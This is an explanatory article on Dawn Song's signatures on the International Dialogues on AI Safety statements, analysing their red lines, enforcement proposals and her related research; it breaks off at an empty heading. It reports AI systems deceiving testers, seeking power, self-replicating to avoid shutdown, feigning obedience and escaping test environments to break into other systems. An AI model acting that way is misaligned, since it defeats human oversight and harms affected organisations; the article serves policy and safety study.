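# Dawn Song and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

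## The meetings, and which statements Song signed

Dawn Song is a computer security researcher and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. She signed at least two of the five joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists discuss how to prevent catastrophes from AI. Her name is on all the published lists of signatories for the Oxford statement of October 2023 and the Beijing statement of March 2024, but on only some of the lists for the Venice statement of September 2024. It is not on the list for the Shanghai statement of July 2025, and it is unknown whether she signed the London statement of April 2026.

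The Oxford statement lists Song as professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley and founder of Oasis Labs, a data-privacy company. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) in Beijing introduced her to Chinese readers as the most-cited scholar in AI security and privacy, without giving figures. Her documented role in the dialogues is as a signatory, meaning that the organisers list her as endorsing a statement. She did not convene the dialogues.

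### Conveners and organisers

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang called the first meeting. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University, have won the Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize. Russell teaches at Berkeley, as Song does, and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua AIR.

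IDAIS is a track II dialogue, in which people discuss matters between states without speaking for their governments, unlike track I negotiations between officials. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, counts the Oxford and Beijing statements among the results of track II work. The format has a Cold War precedent in the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from East and West to discuss nuclear weapons. Gardels draws this comparison in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, but is not a detached observer, having co-founded the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting. Signatories commit only themselves, not their governments or universities, even when they hold public posts, as does Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority, who signed at Venice.

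The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) now runs the series, but it did not exist at the time of the first meeting. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, organised that meeting with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop the event and later founded SAIF. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, FAR.AI's history of the project, says that SAIF began as a fiscally sponsored project, with FAR.AI providing its legal and financial structure, and became independent in the second half of 2024. SAIF is a US non-profit that takes no funding from corporate AI laboratories, and it calls IDAIS its flagship programme.

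### The five meetings

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, so the organisers call it IDAIS-Oxford. Tsinghua AIR and the ITU both date it to 18–20 October 2023, and Tsinghua AIR counts more than 20 scientists and governance experts. The statement came out on 31 October, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), places the meeting "earlier this month". The organisers' website has since given 31 October as the date of the meeting, apparently confusing it with the release. Gardels puts the meeting at Bletchley Park, the site of the government summit.

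The second meeting took place on 10–11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace in Beijing. SAIF hosted it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The meeting's statement concerned red lines, which are capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should have or show, whatever the benefit. One example is an AI system copying itself autonomously. On the second day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives.

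The group held its third meeting at the Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice in September 2024, with the Berggruen Institute as co-host. The organisers' website gives the dates as 5–8 September, but FAR.AI's report, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives 6–8 September, which fits better with the three days that both describe. The participants spent the first half of the meeting developing a statement, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state.

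The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025 and dealt with deception by AI systems. SAIF's partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The fifth took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the dates and reprints the statement, which is about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Of the five meetings' subjects, this one is closest to Song's own field.

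### What the signatory lists show

Two lists cover more than one meeting. FAR.AI's IDAIS page has one entry for each person, tagged with the statements they signed. A March 2026 copy of the IDAIS site, hosted by a third party, has a separate list of names under each statement.

| Statement | FAR.AI's IDAIS page | March 2026 copy of the IDAIS site | Other evidence | Did Song sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
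| Oxford, 2023 | Yes | Yes | CHAI, Tsinghua AIR and ITU name her | Yes |
| Beijing, 2024 | Yes | Yes | None found | Yes |
| Venice, 2024 | Yes | No | None found | Disputed |
| Shanghai, 2025 | No tag, but tags incomplete | No | None found | Probably not |
| London, 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Published accounts do not name her | Unknown |

The evidence that Song signed is strongest for the Oxford statement. CHAI published it on the day of its release with 19 signatories, including Song. The March 2026 copy has the same 19 names.

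The evidence that Song signed the Beijing statement comes from the two later lists, which are not independent of each other. Both contain the same error message from a grammar-checking browser extension in the entry for the businessman Edward Tian. Both also describe Karine Perset, an official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a title that seems to come from another signatory's entry. The two lists must draw on the same set of profiles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sources. Still, no published list contradicts the Beijing signature.

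Venice is harder. Across the first three statements the two lists differ at only four points, and each time FAR.AI's page has a name that the copy lacks:

- McGurk, for Oxford
- McGurk, for Beijing
- Ya-Qin Zhang, for Venice
- Song, for Venice

McGurk is not on the original Oxford list, so FAR.AI is wrong on the first of these. Its tags can be wrong, so a Venice tag does not by itself prove that Song signed.

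The copy omits Zhang's name, most likely by mistake. Zhang was one of the conveners at Venice, and Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) places him at the meeting. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* shows him in a photograph with the other three conveners and quotes him praising the dialogues' statements. Neither source shows that he signed, but it would be very odd for a convener to promote the series in this way and decline to sign. The copy could have dropped Song's name by the same kind of mistake.

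If anything, the evidence slightly favours Song having signed. McGurk helped to develop the Oxford meeting and co-founded SAIF, so someone compiling the page might have tagged him for every event by mistake. That explanation does not fit Song, who was not on the staff. But this is a guess about how an error arose, and a list of signatories published with the Venice statement in September 2024 would be far better evidence. Tsinghua AIR reprinted the full text that month, in Chinese and English, but without signatures.

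FAR.AI's IDAIS page does not help establish whether Song signed the Shanghai statement, because for that meeting it tags only the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, although it describes Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and Russell as attending. Song is not among the 32 Shanghai signatories listed in the copy. She therefore probably did not sign, but the likely mistake over Zhang means this is not certain.

The copy predates the London meeting. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), from Tsinghua IIIS, which Yao heads, names the four conveners as signatories in its text and refers to numerous others. Song could be one of those others.

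Song's absence from one list, or even two, is also poor evidence that she objected to a text or withdrew her support for the series. People may miss a meeting, receive no invitation or not reply in time. Other signatories are missing from some lists too. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, appears on the lists for Oxford and Shanghai but not on those for the two meetings in between. HongJiang Zhang and Zeng Yi signed the first three statements but are absent from the Shanghai list.

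### What a signature can establish

Song's signature on a statement shows that she endorsed it jointly with others, but not that she attended the meeting. Hinton signed the Venice statement but took part remotely, according to a New York Times report reposted by Portside. Fu Ying, Zeng Yi and the governance scholar Xue Lan also took part remotely, as recorded in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). Both Venice lists include all four without distinguishing them from those who attended in person.

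There is some evidence that Song attended the Oxford meeting at Ditchley Park. Tsinghua AIR writes that some of the participants signed the statement, and then names her among the signatories. Read literally, this makes her a participant, but the sentence describes the group in general and doesn't report anything she did there. There is no comparable evidence for the Beijing meeting. FAR.AI's report names seven of the participants there, and Song is not among them.

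A signature also doesn't show who wrote the text. CHAI credits the Oxford statement to the attendees collectively, and the reports on Venice and London also describe joint drafting. None of them attributes a passage to a particular person. Song may have argued over the wording or just read a finished draft and agreed to it.

No photograph caption, agenda or post found for any of the five meetings names Song as attending, and none of the published accounts quotes her about them. The Oxford release quotes the four conveners, and FAR.AI's reports quote Bengio on Beijing and Zhang on Venice. The captions to the Venice photographs name the conveners and a few other participants. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* carries an IDAIS photograph of the Beijing meeting, but the caption names nobody.

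## What the statements ask for

The Oxford and Beijing statements, the two that Song certainly signed, each run to a page or two. The Oxford text lists duties for governments and AI developers. The Beijing text adds five red lines and some means of enforcing them. Neither has legal force, and both leave most of their thresholds undefined, so their meaning depends heavily on single words.

### Oxford: duties for governments and developers

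The Oxford signatories agreed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The two main dangers they had in mind were people misusing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) and future systems escaping human control. The text CHAI published attaches a different condition to each duty.

| Duty | Who bears it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Register the creation, sale or use of a model | Anyone who makes, sells or uses it | The model is above "a certain capability threshold" |
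| Undergo independent audits of information security and model safety | Developers | They develop frontier models |
| Give authorities risk assessments, risk-management policies and predictions of system behaviour | Developers | No condition given |
| Show regulators that a system will not cross red lines | Developers | Before deployment, and during training for the most advanced models |
| Shut down a system and all its copies | No one named, but governments should preserve the capacity | The system crosses a red line |
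| Spend at least one third of AI research and development on safety | Leading developers, with governments funding outside research in the same proportion | At all times |
| Monitor large data centres and track AI incidents | Governments | At all times |

One third is the only figure in the statement. The statement gives no number or test for the capability threshold that triggers registration, so a government adopting the proposal would have to devise both. The duty to register also covers open-source copies and derivatives, so anyone who downloaded and modified a model above the threshold would have to register too.

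Open models also make the shutdown duty hard to carry out, and the Oxford text does not include a solution. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), anyone can keep a private copy, and no government can be sure of shutting down every copy.

Developers would also have to tell the authorities how they expected a system to behave in third-party tests and after release, a less familiar requirement than audits or registration. The text gives no reason for it, but a regulator could compare the predictions with the results, and repeated errors would show that a developer did not understand its own system.

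Oxford recommends "clear red lines" without naming any. It says developers should satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross the lines. The Chinese version is stricter because developers "must" prove this to obtain the regulators' approval, which comes close to a licence. Two of the conveners also went further than the English text in their remarks for the release. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training as well as before deployment, and Russell said that those who could not do so should not build or deploy their systems. Song's signature covers only the statement.

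The statement's funding request is also loosely worded. It asks leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development to safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion", without making clear what the governments' share is a proportion of. The Beijing statement is clearer, asking both developers and government funders for at least one third of their AI research and development budgets. Neither text defines safety research, so a company could meet part of the target by relabelling work it already does.

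### Beijing: the five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) provides the list of red lines that the Oxford statement lacked. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and said they would add to it at later meetings. Three of the five red lines ban an ability, one bans an action, and one bans an effect on what people can do.

| Red line | What the text bans | Words that set the threshold |
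|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | An ability: no system should "be able to" make copies or better versions of itself | "without explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | An action: no system should "take actions" to increase its power and influence | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | An effect: no system should increase actors' ability to design weapons of mass destruction | "substantially" |
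| Cyberattacks | An ability: no system should "be able to" execute damaging attacks | "autonomously"; "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | An ability: no system should "be able to" mislead its designers or regulators about the other four lines | "consistently" |

Whether a ban covers an ability or an action affects how it can be enforced. Testers can try to draw a banned ability out of a system in a closed environment before its release. If they succeed, they have shown that the system has broken the ban before anyone is harmed. If they fail, they may not have tried hard enough. A ban on an action is broken only when a system takes that action. Testers can look for warning signs in simulations, but a system that behaves well in every test may behave differently after release, and the first clear breach may come only then.

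A ban on an ability is also much stricter, because it rules out a system that could launch a serious cyberattack but never would, including one that a security team wants in order to test its own defences.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** This line covers both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". The phrase "approval and assistance" is ambiguous. If a company gives an AI system permission to train its successor and the system does all the work itself, it has approval but no assistance. That crosses the line if the text strictly requires both, but not on a looser reading in which human approval is enough.

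Self-replication is easier to test for than self-improvement. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on a website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, suggests that self-replication may suit a technical definition because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The article puts self-improvement under the same heading, but researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous AI research would work, and even supporters saw problems in applying them. Self-improvement could include something as ordinary as an AI system optimising a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. A narrower definition also has a drawback, which one participant described as "the more concrete your red line,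 the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk.

The line on **power seeking** is the only one that plainly bans an action, and its scope depends entirely on the word "unduly". The article on global red lines uses it as the example of a line that is hard to test. It is unclear whether a persuasive answer counts as seeking influence, or whether acquiring more computing power to finish a user's task does. The article proposes a definition that still bans an action, roughly one that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. This is easier to measure, but it drops "unduly", so it would also prohibit some harmless behaviour.

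**Assisting weapon development.** This line depends on what the system does for its users, which makes it more testable in advance than its wording suggests. Researchers can give one group an AI system and another only the internet, then compare how well they do on a relevant task. The result is harder to judge. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), to which Russell contributed, points out that what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A system might help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all, and the Beijing text does not specify which of them matters.

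The line mentions designing weapons but not building or acquiring them. A second clause, on violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions, probably widens the scope, since those treaties also ban production and stockpiling. The sentence can mean that AI should not help others violate the conventions or that AI itself should not violate them. The first reading makes more sense because the conventions bind states.

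The red line on cyberattacks is the closest to Song's own field. It applies only to attacks that a system can execute "autonomously", so a system that helps a human criminal plan and write an attack seems to fall outside it, however capable the system is. The text gives no threshold for "serious financial losses". Testers would also have to estimate the damage, because an attack on a closed test network causes no real losses.

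**Deception.** The last line covers only systems that can "consistently" mislead their designers or regulators about whether they are able or likely to cross one of the other four lines, not lying in general. It is meant to protect the tests for those lines, which are worthless if the system can fool the testers. But a system with this ability might also be able to hide it, so a clean test result proves less about this ability than about any of the others.

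The statement Song signed mixes abilities and behaviours, and it is unclear whether the drafters chose these differences in wording deliberately. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describes a ban on developing systems that "can" replicate, improve, seek power or deceive, which makes power seeking an ability as well. The World Economic Forum article, which cites the Beijing statement as exploring a similar concept, instead treats self-replication and hacking as behaviours that systems must not engage in.

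### Enforcing the Beijing lines

The signatories thought "a concerted effort" could keep AI systems from crossing the lines. They grouped the necessary measures under three headings.

The first is governance. States should immediately require registration of AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. The Oxford statement had mentioned only capability. A developer can estimate the computing power for a training run beforehand, but can't measure a model's capability until the model exists. Registration should also give governments the means to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. National regulators should then adopt globally aligned rules, and a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. In the longer run, the signatories wanted multilateral institutions to govern the development of artificial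 general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most tasks.

The Beijing text would put pressure on the country that failed to regulate a dangerous system, instead of the Oxford text's penalty of shutting down the system. It also omits Oxford's demand to terminate every copy.

On measurement and evaluation, the signatories asked for working tests of each line before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing it. They wanted investment in red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and in automated evaluations under human oversight. Developers would again bear the burden of proof, which they could meet through, for example, "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs".

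Those kinds of evidence differ greatly in how hard they are to produce. An evaluation can show that a system has an ability, or give some reason to think that it does not. Showing that a system will never take an action requires something closer to a guarantee. The article on global red lines concludes that developers "probably" could not supply one for current large language models, because the models' inner workings are opaque and a proper analysis would probably find that they do cross the lines. The article does not suggest lowering the standard. It compares AI to nuclear power, where an operator must demonstrate a very low chance of failure before starting a plant, even if it does not yet know how to build one that safe.

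The proposals on technical collaboration are the least detailed. The signatories proposed visiting-researcher programmes, conferences and workshops, and called for one third of research budgets to go to safety.

### Venice: from red lines to a system of checks

IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), contains three proposals. They show how the group meant to make the red lines from its Beijing statement work, but they are weaker evidence of Song's views because her signature on the Venice statement is disputed.

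Under emergency preparedness agreements, each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires (agreed warning signs that call for a response). The authorities and outside experts would also prepare incident reporting and contingency plans. Conditional market access is again one possible way to make states comply.

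Under the safety assurance framework, developers would have to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would stay within red lines like those agreed in Beijing. To organise this, the signatories proposed early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may cross or come close to a red line. They presented the idea as building on the voluntary safety policies that some AI companies already had.

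Under the cyberattack line, for example, a model that is poor at hacking falls below the early-warning threshold and needs only limited testing. If a later model can break into some well-defended networks with little help, it is above the threshold, and the developer has to submit a safety case before deploying it. In many industries, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The Venice text sets a higher standard, requiring "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community". It also gives states the option of requiring independent experts to approve the case before further training or deployment. After release, the developer would monitor the model, and automatic checks would shut it down if it operated outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

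This arrangement partly solves the problem with action bans. Early-warning thresholds are based on ability, which testers can measure in advance. The safety case has to cover how the system will behave, and monitoring may catch what the safety case missed. But the framework still relies on developers being able to write a convincing safety case, and the signatories conceded that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They also thought scientists needed to reach further agreement on the red lines themselves.

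The third proposal is for independent research on verification, meaning ways to check whether developers' and states' claims about the safety of AI systems are true. At first, states would use verification to confirm a company's test results and see whether the promised safeguards were in place. Later, they might use it on one another, for instance to check whether a government had declared all its large training runs. Possible methods include independent audits, software that keeps audit trails, and mechanisms in AI chips. Some of these would have to work without exposing commercial or state secrets, which required more research. Without verification, the international audits proposed in Beijing would depend largely on what countries reported about themselves. The signatories wanted governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for the research through global funds amounting to "a significant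 fraction" of AI research spending, a vaguer target than one third.

### Shanghai and London

The Shanghai statement of July 2025, which Song probably did not sign, deals with AI systems that deceive people and escape their control. Its signatories held that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, points out in its *Special Edition* that earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. The signatories called for safety assurance from developers, including testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and for research into systems that are safe by design. They also wanted verifiable red lines on behaviour, which FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* explains as actions that AI must never take. Most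 of the red lines in the Beijing statement had concerned abilities instead, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the wider debate as largely focused on capabilities too. Red lines on behaviour let developers build more capable systems, but compliance is harder to verify before release, which makes the call for verifiable lines ambitious.

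The London statement of April 2026, which Song may or may not have signed, deals with people who misuse AI. In the English text that Tsinghua AIR reprinted, the signatories forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They used "non-state actors" to mean individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. Their six priorities for cybersecurity were to protect critical infrastructure, evaluate models for attack capabilities, test models before release and delay them where necessary, control access, share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and invest in long-term resilience. Their firmest demand was for testing, which capability thresholds would trigger under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Defenders would get early access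 to powerful models so that they could repair weaknesses first. The signatories expected the danger in biology to grow more slowly. They asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and for developers to filter the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models. They described releases of such models as irreversible, a problem that Oxford's demand to shut down every copy had not addressed.

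### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The Oxford statement set out general duties, the Beijing statement called for prohibitions and gave a first outline of enforcement, and the Venice statement focused on enforcement. By the London statement, the signatories were forecasting a specific harm within a year. Only Song's signatures on the Oxford and Beijing statements are certain.

The time frame also became more immediate. The Oxford signatories spoke of existential risk "in the coming decades" and the Beijing signatories of risks "within our lifetimes". The Venice signatories said catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time". The Shanghai statement described behaviour that some systems already showed, and the main forecast in the London statement runs to about April 2027.

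The group's concern about cyberattacks changed between the Beijing and London statements. In Beijing, the group wanted to rule out AI systems that could carry out serious attacks on their own. In London, it worried about people with few resources attacking with existing AI systems, a case the Beijing wording mostly leaves out. The London text does not use the term "red line". Its signatories thought some damage was now likely and hoped to keep it "below societal-scale".

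## What Song has written and signed elsewhere

Song's other writing and signatures suggest that her Oxford and Beijing signatures reflect a considered view. She signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI five months before the first meeting. She then co-wrote, with all four conveners, a paper that includes most of the demands in the Oxford statement, and in 2025 she signed a call for international red lines. Her own research measures an ability close to one that the Beijing statement would forbid. Most of this evidence is joint work, though, and no text found with her as sole author defends the Beijing list.

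### The extinction statement

Song signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published in May 2023. It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Her name is sixth on the list of signatories, after Hinton, Bengio and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The sentence proposes no remedy, so people who disagreed about regulation could all sign it. Song's signature shows that she had endorsed the premise of the Oxford statement, that AI may threaten humanity's existence, before anyone asked her to endorse that statement. It does not show whether she favoured red lines or cooperation with China.

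### The paper with the conveners

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, is a much better guide to Song's views on policy. It was published in October 2023, the month of the Oxford meeting, and Song is fourth of its 24 authors. Its demands overlap heavily with those of the Oxford statement, but the two differ on who has to prove what.

| Subject | *Managing AI Risks* | Oxford statement |
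|---|---|---|
| Safety funding | At least one third of AI research budgets at major companies and public funders, for safety and ethical use | At least one third at leading developers, with governments funding outside research in the same proportion |
| Registration | Yes, but without undue bureaucracy for small, predictable models | Yes, above a capability threshold, including open-source copies |
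| Checks before release | Regulators get access to test for dangerous abilities | Developers undergo independent audits and show that systems will not cross red lines |
| Monitoring | Model development, supercomputer use and incidents, with protection for whistleblowers | Large data centres and incidents |
| Red lines | Companies commit in advance to safety measures if they find "red-line capabilities" | Governments define lines and require shutdown when a system crosses them |
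| Emergency powers | Governments can license or pause development of exceptionally capable systems | Governments can shut down a system and all its copies |
| Legal liability | Developers and owners answer for harms they could have foreseen and prevented | No provision |

Under the paper's scheme, regulators look for dangerous abilities, while the Oxford text calls on developers to show that a system will not cross a line, which is harder. The paper also includes no demand for the power to terminate every copy of a system. Song's authorship of the paper therefore supports the Oxford demands on funding, registration and monitoring, but her signature on the Oxford text is the only evidence that she supports the shutdown duty.

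The paper makes tougher recommendations for models that might escape human control. It recommends that governments be ready to halt development and to require information security that could withstand state-level hackers, until adequate protections exist. A licence to develop such a model would apply before there was a model to audit.

The paper's examples of dangerous abilities also resemble those in the Beijing statement, which came five months later. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to test for autonomous self-replication, breaking into computer systems and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. Three of the five Beijing red lines cover roughly the same abilities. The other two concern power seeking and deception. The paper does not include these in its examples for testing, but it does describe the danger that systems might acquire money, influence decision-makers or feign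 obedience.

Much of the paper's account of losing control of AI is about computer security. It calls the control of software "an old and unsolved problem", citing computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine. A future AI system might spread across servers in the same way to avoid being switched off. AI assistants already wrote a large share of the world's code, so such a system might also plant weaknesses there and later exploit them to take over communications, banking or military networks. Computer security is Song's field, and she may have contributed this argument, but the paper does not record who wrote which part.

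Authorship still counts for more than a signature on a statement, because scientific authors normally approve the final text and share responsibility for it. Song kept her name on the paper through its revision for the journal *Science*, which published it in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) names her among the 25 co-authors of that version. The *Science* version came out two months after the Beijing meeting, so she put her name to similar proposals before and after it.

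The paper and the IDAIS statements are not independent evidence, however. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang are all co-authors of the paper, and it would be surprising if they had recommended something very different in the month of their first meeting. The paper does add evidence that Song worked with this group on a detailed text, rather than only signing a short one.

### What her research shows about cyberattacks

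Song's technical work is most relevant to the Beijing line on cyberattacks. With Zhun Wang, Tianneng Shi and other colleagues, she introduced *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark for how well AI agents can reproduce real software vulnerabilities. Its 1,507 tasks come from 188 open-source projects. In the main version of a task, the agent receives a written description of a known vulnerability and the unpatched source code, and must produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw.

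The benchmark checks each attempt automatically by running the agent's input on the program before and after the repair. The agent succeeds if the input crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one. This rules out inputs that crash the program for unrelated reasons, and no one has to judge whether an attack looks plausible.

In the first results, the best combination of agent and model, OpenHands with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 11.9% of tasks. Less than a year later, in April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. The agents were set up differently, which may explain part of the increase, but an increase this large is hard to explain by set-up alone.

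Even a perfect score would not show that a model had crossed the Beijing line. The agent is told what the flaw is, whereas an attacker usually has to find one. Crashing a program is also easier than taking control of it, and an attacker may then have to move through a network undetected. The benchmark does not measure financial loss, which is part of the Beijing wording. A low score would be only weak evidence that a model had not crossed the line, as with any test for a banned ability.

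In one result outside these limits, agents attempting the benchmark's original tasks found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in current versions of the software. Finding new flaws is closer to what an attacker does, although defenders also want to find them before attackers do.

CyberGym is more useful for setting an early-warning threshold, of the kind proposed at Venice, than for testing whether a system has crossed the line itself. Choosing the threshold score would still require a judgement about acceptable risk that the benchmark cannot provide.

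In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), Song, Wenbo Guo, Yujin Potter and others expected such abilities to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to cover them all. Attackers can also try again when an unreliable tool fails, but a faulty repair can break the system it was meant to protect. And finding a flaw quickly does little for defenders if the repair takes months to install everywhere.

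This supports the worry behind the Beijing line but is harder to reconcile with a ban on an ability. The paper recommends building AI agents for defence, and a good defensive agent needs many of an attacker's skills. The word "autonomously" in the line leaves some room for such agents, because an agent can find and repair flaws without being able to carry out a whole attack, but it is unclear how much. Neither piece of research endorses the ban, so Song's findings are not an argument for the exact wording she signed.

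### Evidence-based policy and red lines

Song has also argued that scientific evidence should guide AI policy. This seems at first to conflict with red lines, which forbid something before it has caused harm. If governments had to wait for evidence of harm, they could not justify banning self-replicating AI until a system had replicated itself and done damage.

The position she has endorsed is less restrictive than that. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), which she wrote with Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang, Fei-Fei Li and other researchers, starts from experts' disagreement about AI's risks. It recommends more research into those risks, more transparency from developers and better monitoring of harms after release. It also proposes deciding in advance which policies should follow if particular conditions arise, such as a model gaining a given capability. People can agree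 on what to do if a capability appears even if they disagree about how likely it is.

The best reply to the apparent conflict is that evidence of a dangerous ability can trigger a duty before there is any evidence of harm, if governments have set the threshold and the duty beforehand. Bengio and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2023, asking companies for "if-then commitments" tied to red-line capabilities until regulation was in place. The *Science* version extended the idea to governments, with rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones. Song makes this reply only as a co-author, and none of these texts presents it as a defence of the Beijing statement.

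The two demands even support each other in places. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Song and much the same group that wrote *A Path* argue that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as respond to it. Several of the Oxford duties would do this, because registration, incident tracking and developers' predictions of how their systems will behave would give regulators information they now lack.

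But the reply only partly resolves the difficulty, because it depends on tests finding the ability in time, and Bengio and colleagues warned that some capabilities come to light only "well after deployment". It also works better for hacking, which testers can measure, than for power seeking or deception. And a conditional duty may be weaker than a prohibition. A company that finds a red-line capability might promise tighter security and carry on, whereas under the Beijing text no system should have that capability at all.

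### The 2025 call and the 2026 letter

Song signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which three organisations launched at the United Nations in September 2025. The campaign's main page lists her as a professor at Berkeley. A separate page, *Individual Signatories*, omits her, but it also omits Bengio and Hinton, who are on the main page. The press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), quotes Bengio and Russell but does not mention her. CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, was one of the organisers, which may be how the call reached her.

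The call's signatories, including Song, ask governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Her signature is the clearest evidence outside IDAIS that she supports red lines as an international policy. It also makes her probable absence from the Shanghai statement look less significant, since Shanghai's signatories had asked for verifiable red lines two months earlier, in July 2025. If she did decline to sign at Shanghai, a general objection to red lines is an unlikely reason.

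Song did not endorse any particular red line by signing the call. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out that the call leaves the lines undefined, unlike an earlier statement that included a ban on autonomous cyberattacks, and that many people signed both. The campaign's website gives examples, including a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. That is narrower than the Beijing line, since a developer could build such an agent and keep it contained. The campaign warns that the site's answers may not reflect every signatory's views, and it has added material since the launch, so these examples cannot be treated as part of what Song signed.

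The call does not mention extinction either, unlike the sentence she had signed in 2023. One of the organisers explained in the discussion of *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* that the word would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing, so its absence is no sign that she had changed her mind. The organisers wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which they saw as a step towards most of the worst outcomes.

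It is unknown whether Song signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). Its 420 signatories include Bengio and, according to *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* (Landymore, 2026), Hinton. The letter followed several incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The signatories want developers to keep models with hacking abilities disconnected from the internet by default, and an international body to set containment standards and record failures. They assume that such models exist and focus on how to contain them, whereas the Beijing line was meant to ban the most dangerous ones. If Song did sign, that would be evidence that she supported containment, but it would not show whether she still wanted the ban.

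## How the statements were received, and whether the red lines have held

Newspapers reported the statements as coming from the field's most famous scientists, and later campaigners cited the Beijing red lines as a precedent. There is much less evidence that the statements changed what governments did. The clearest test of a red line came in 2026, when AI models broke into real organisations' systems during evaluations. Those incidents met two of the three conditions in the Beijing line on cyberattacks, but public evidence does not show that they met the third.

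### The press

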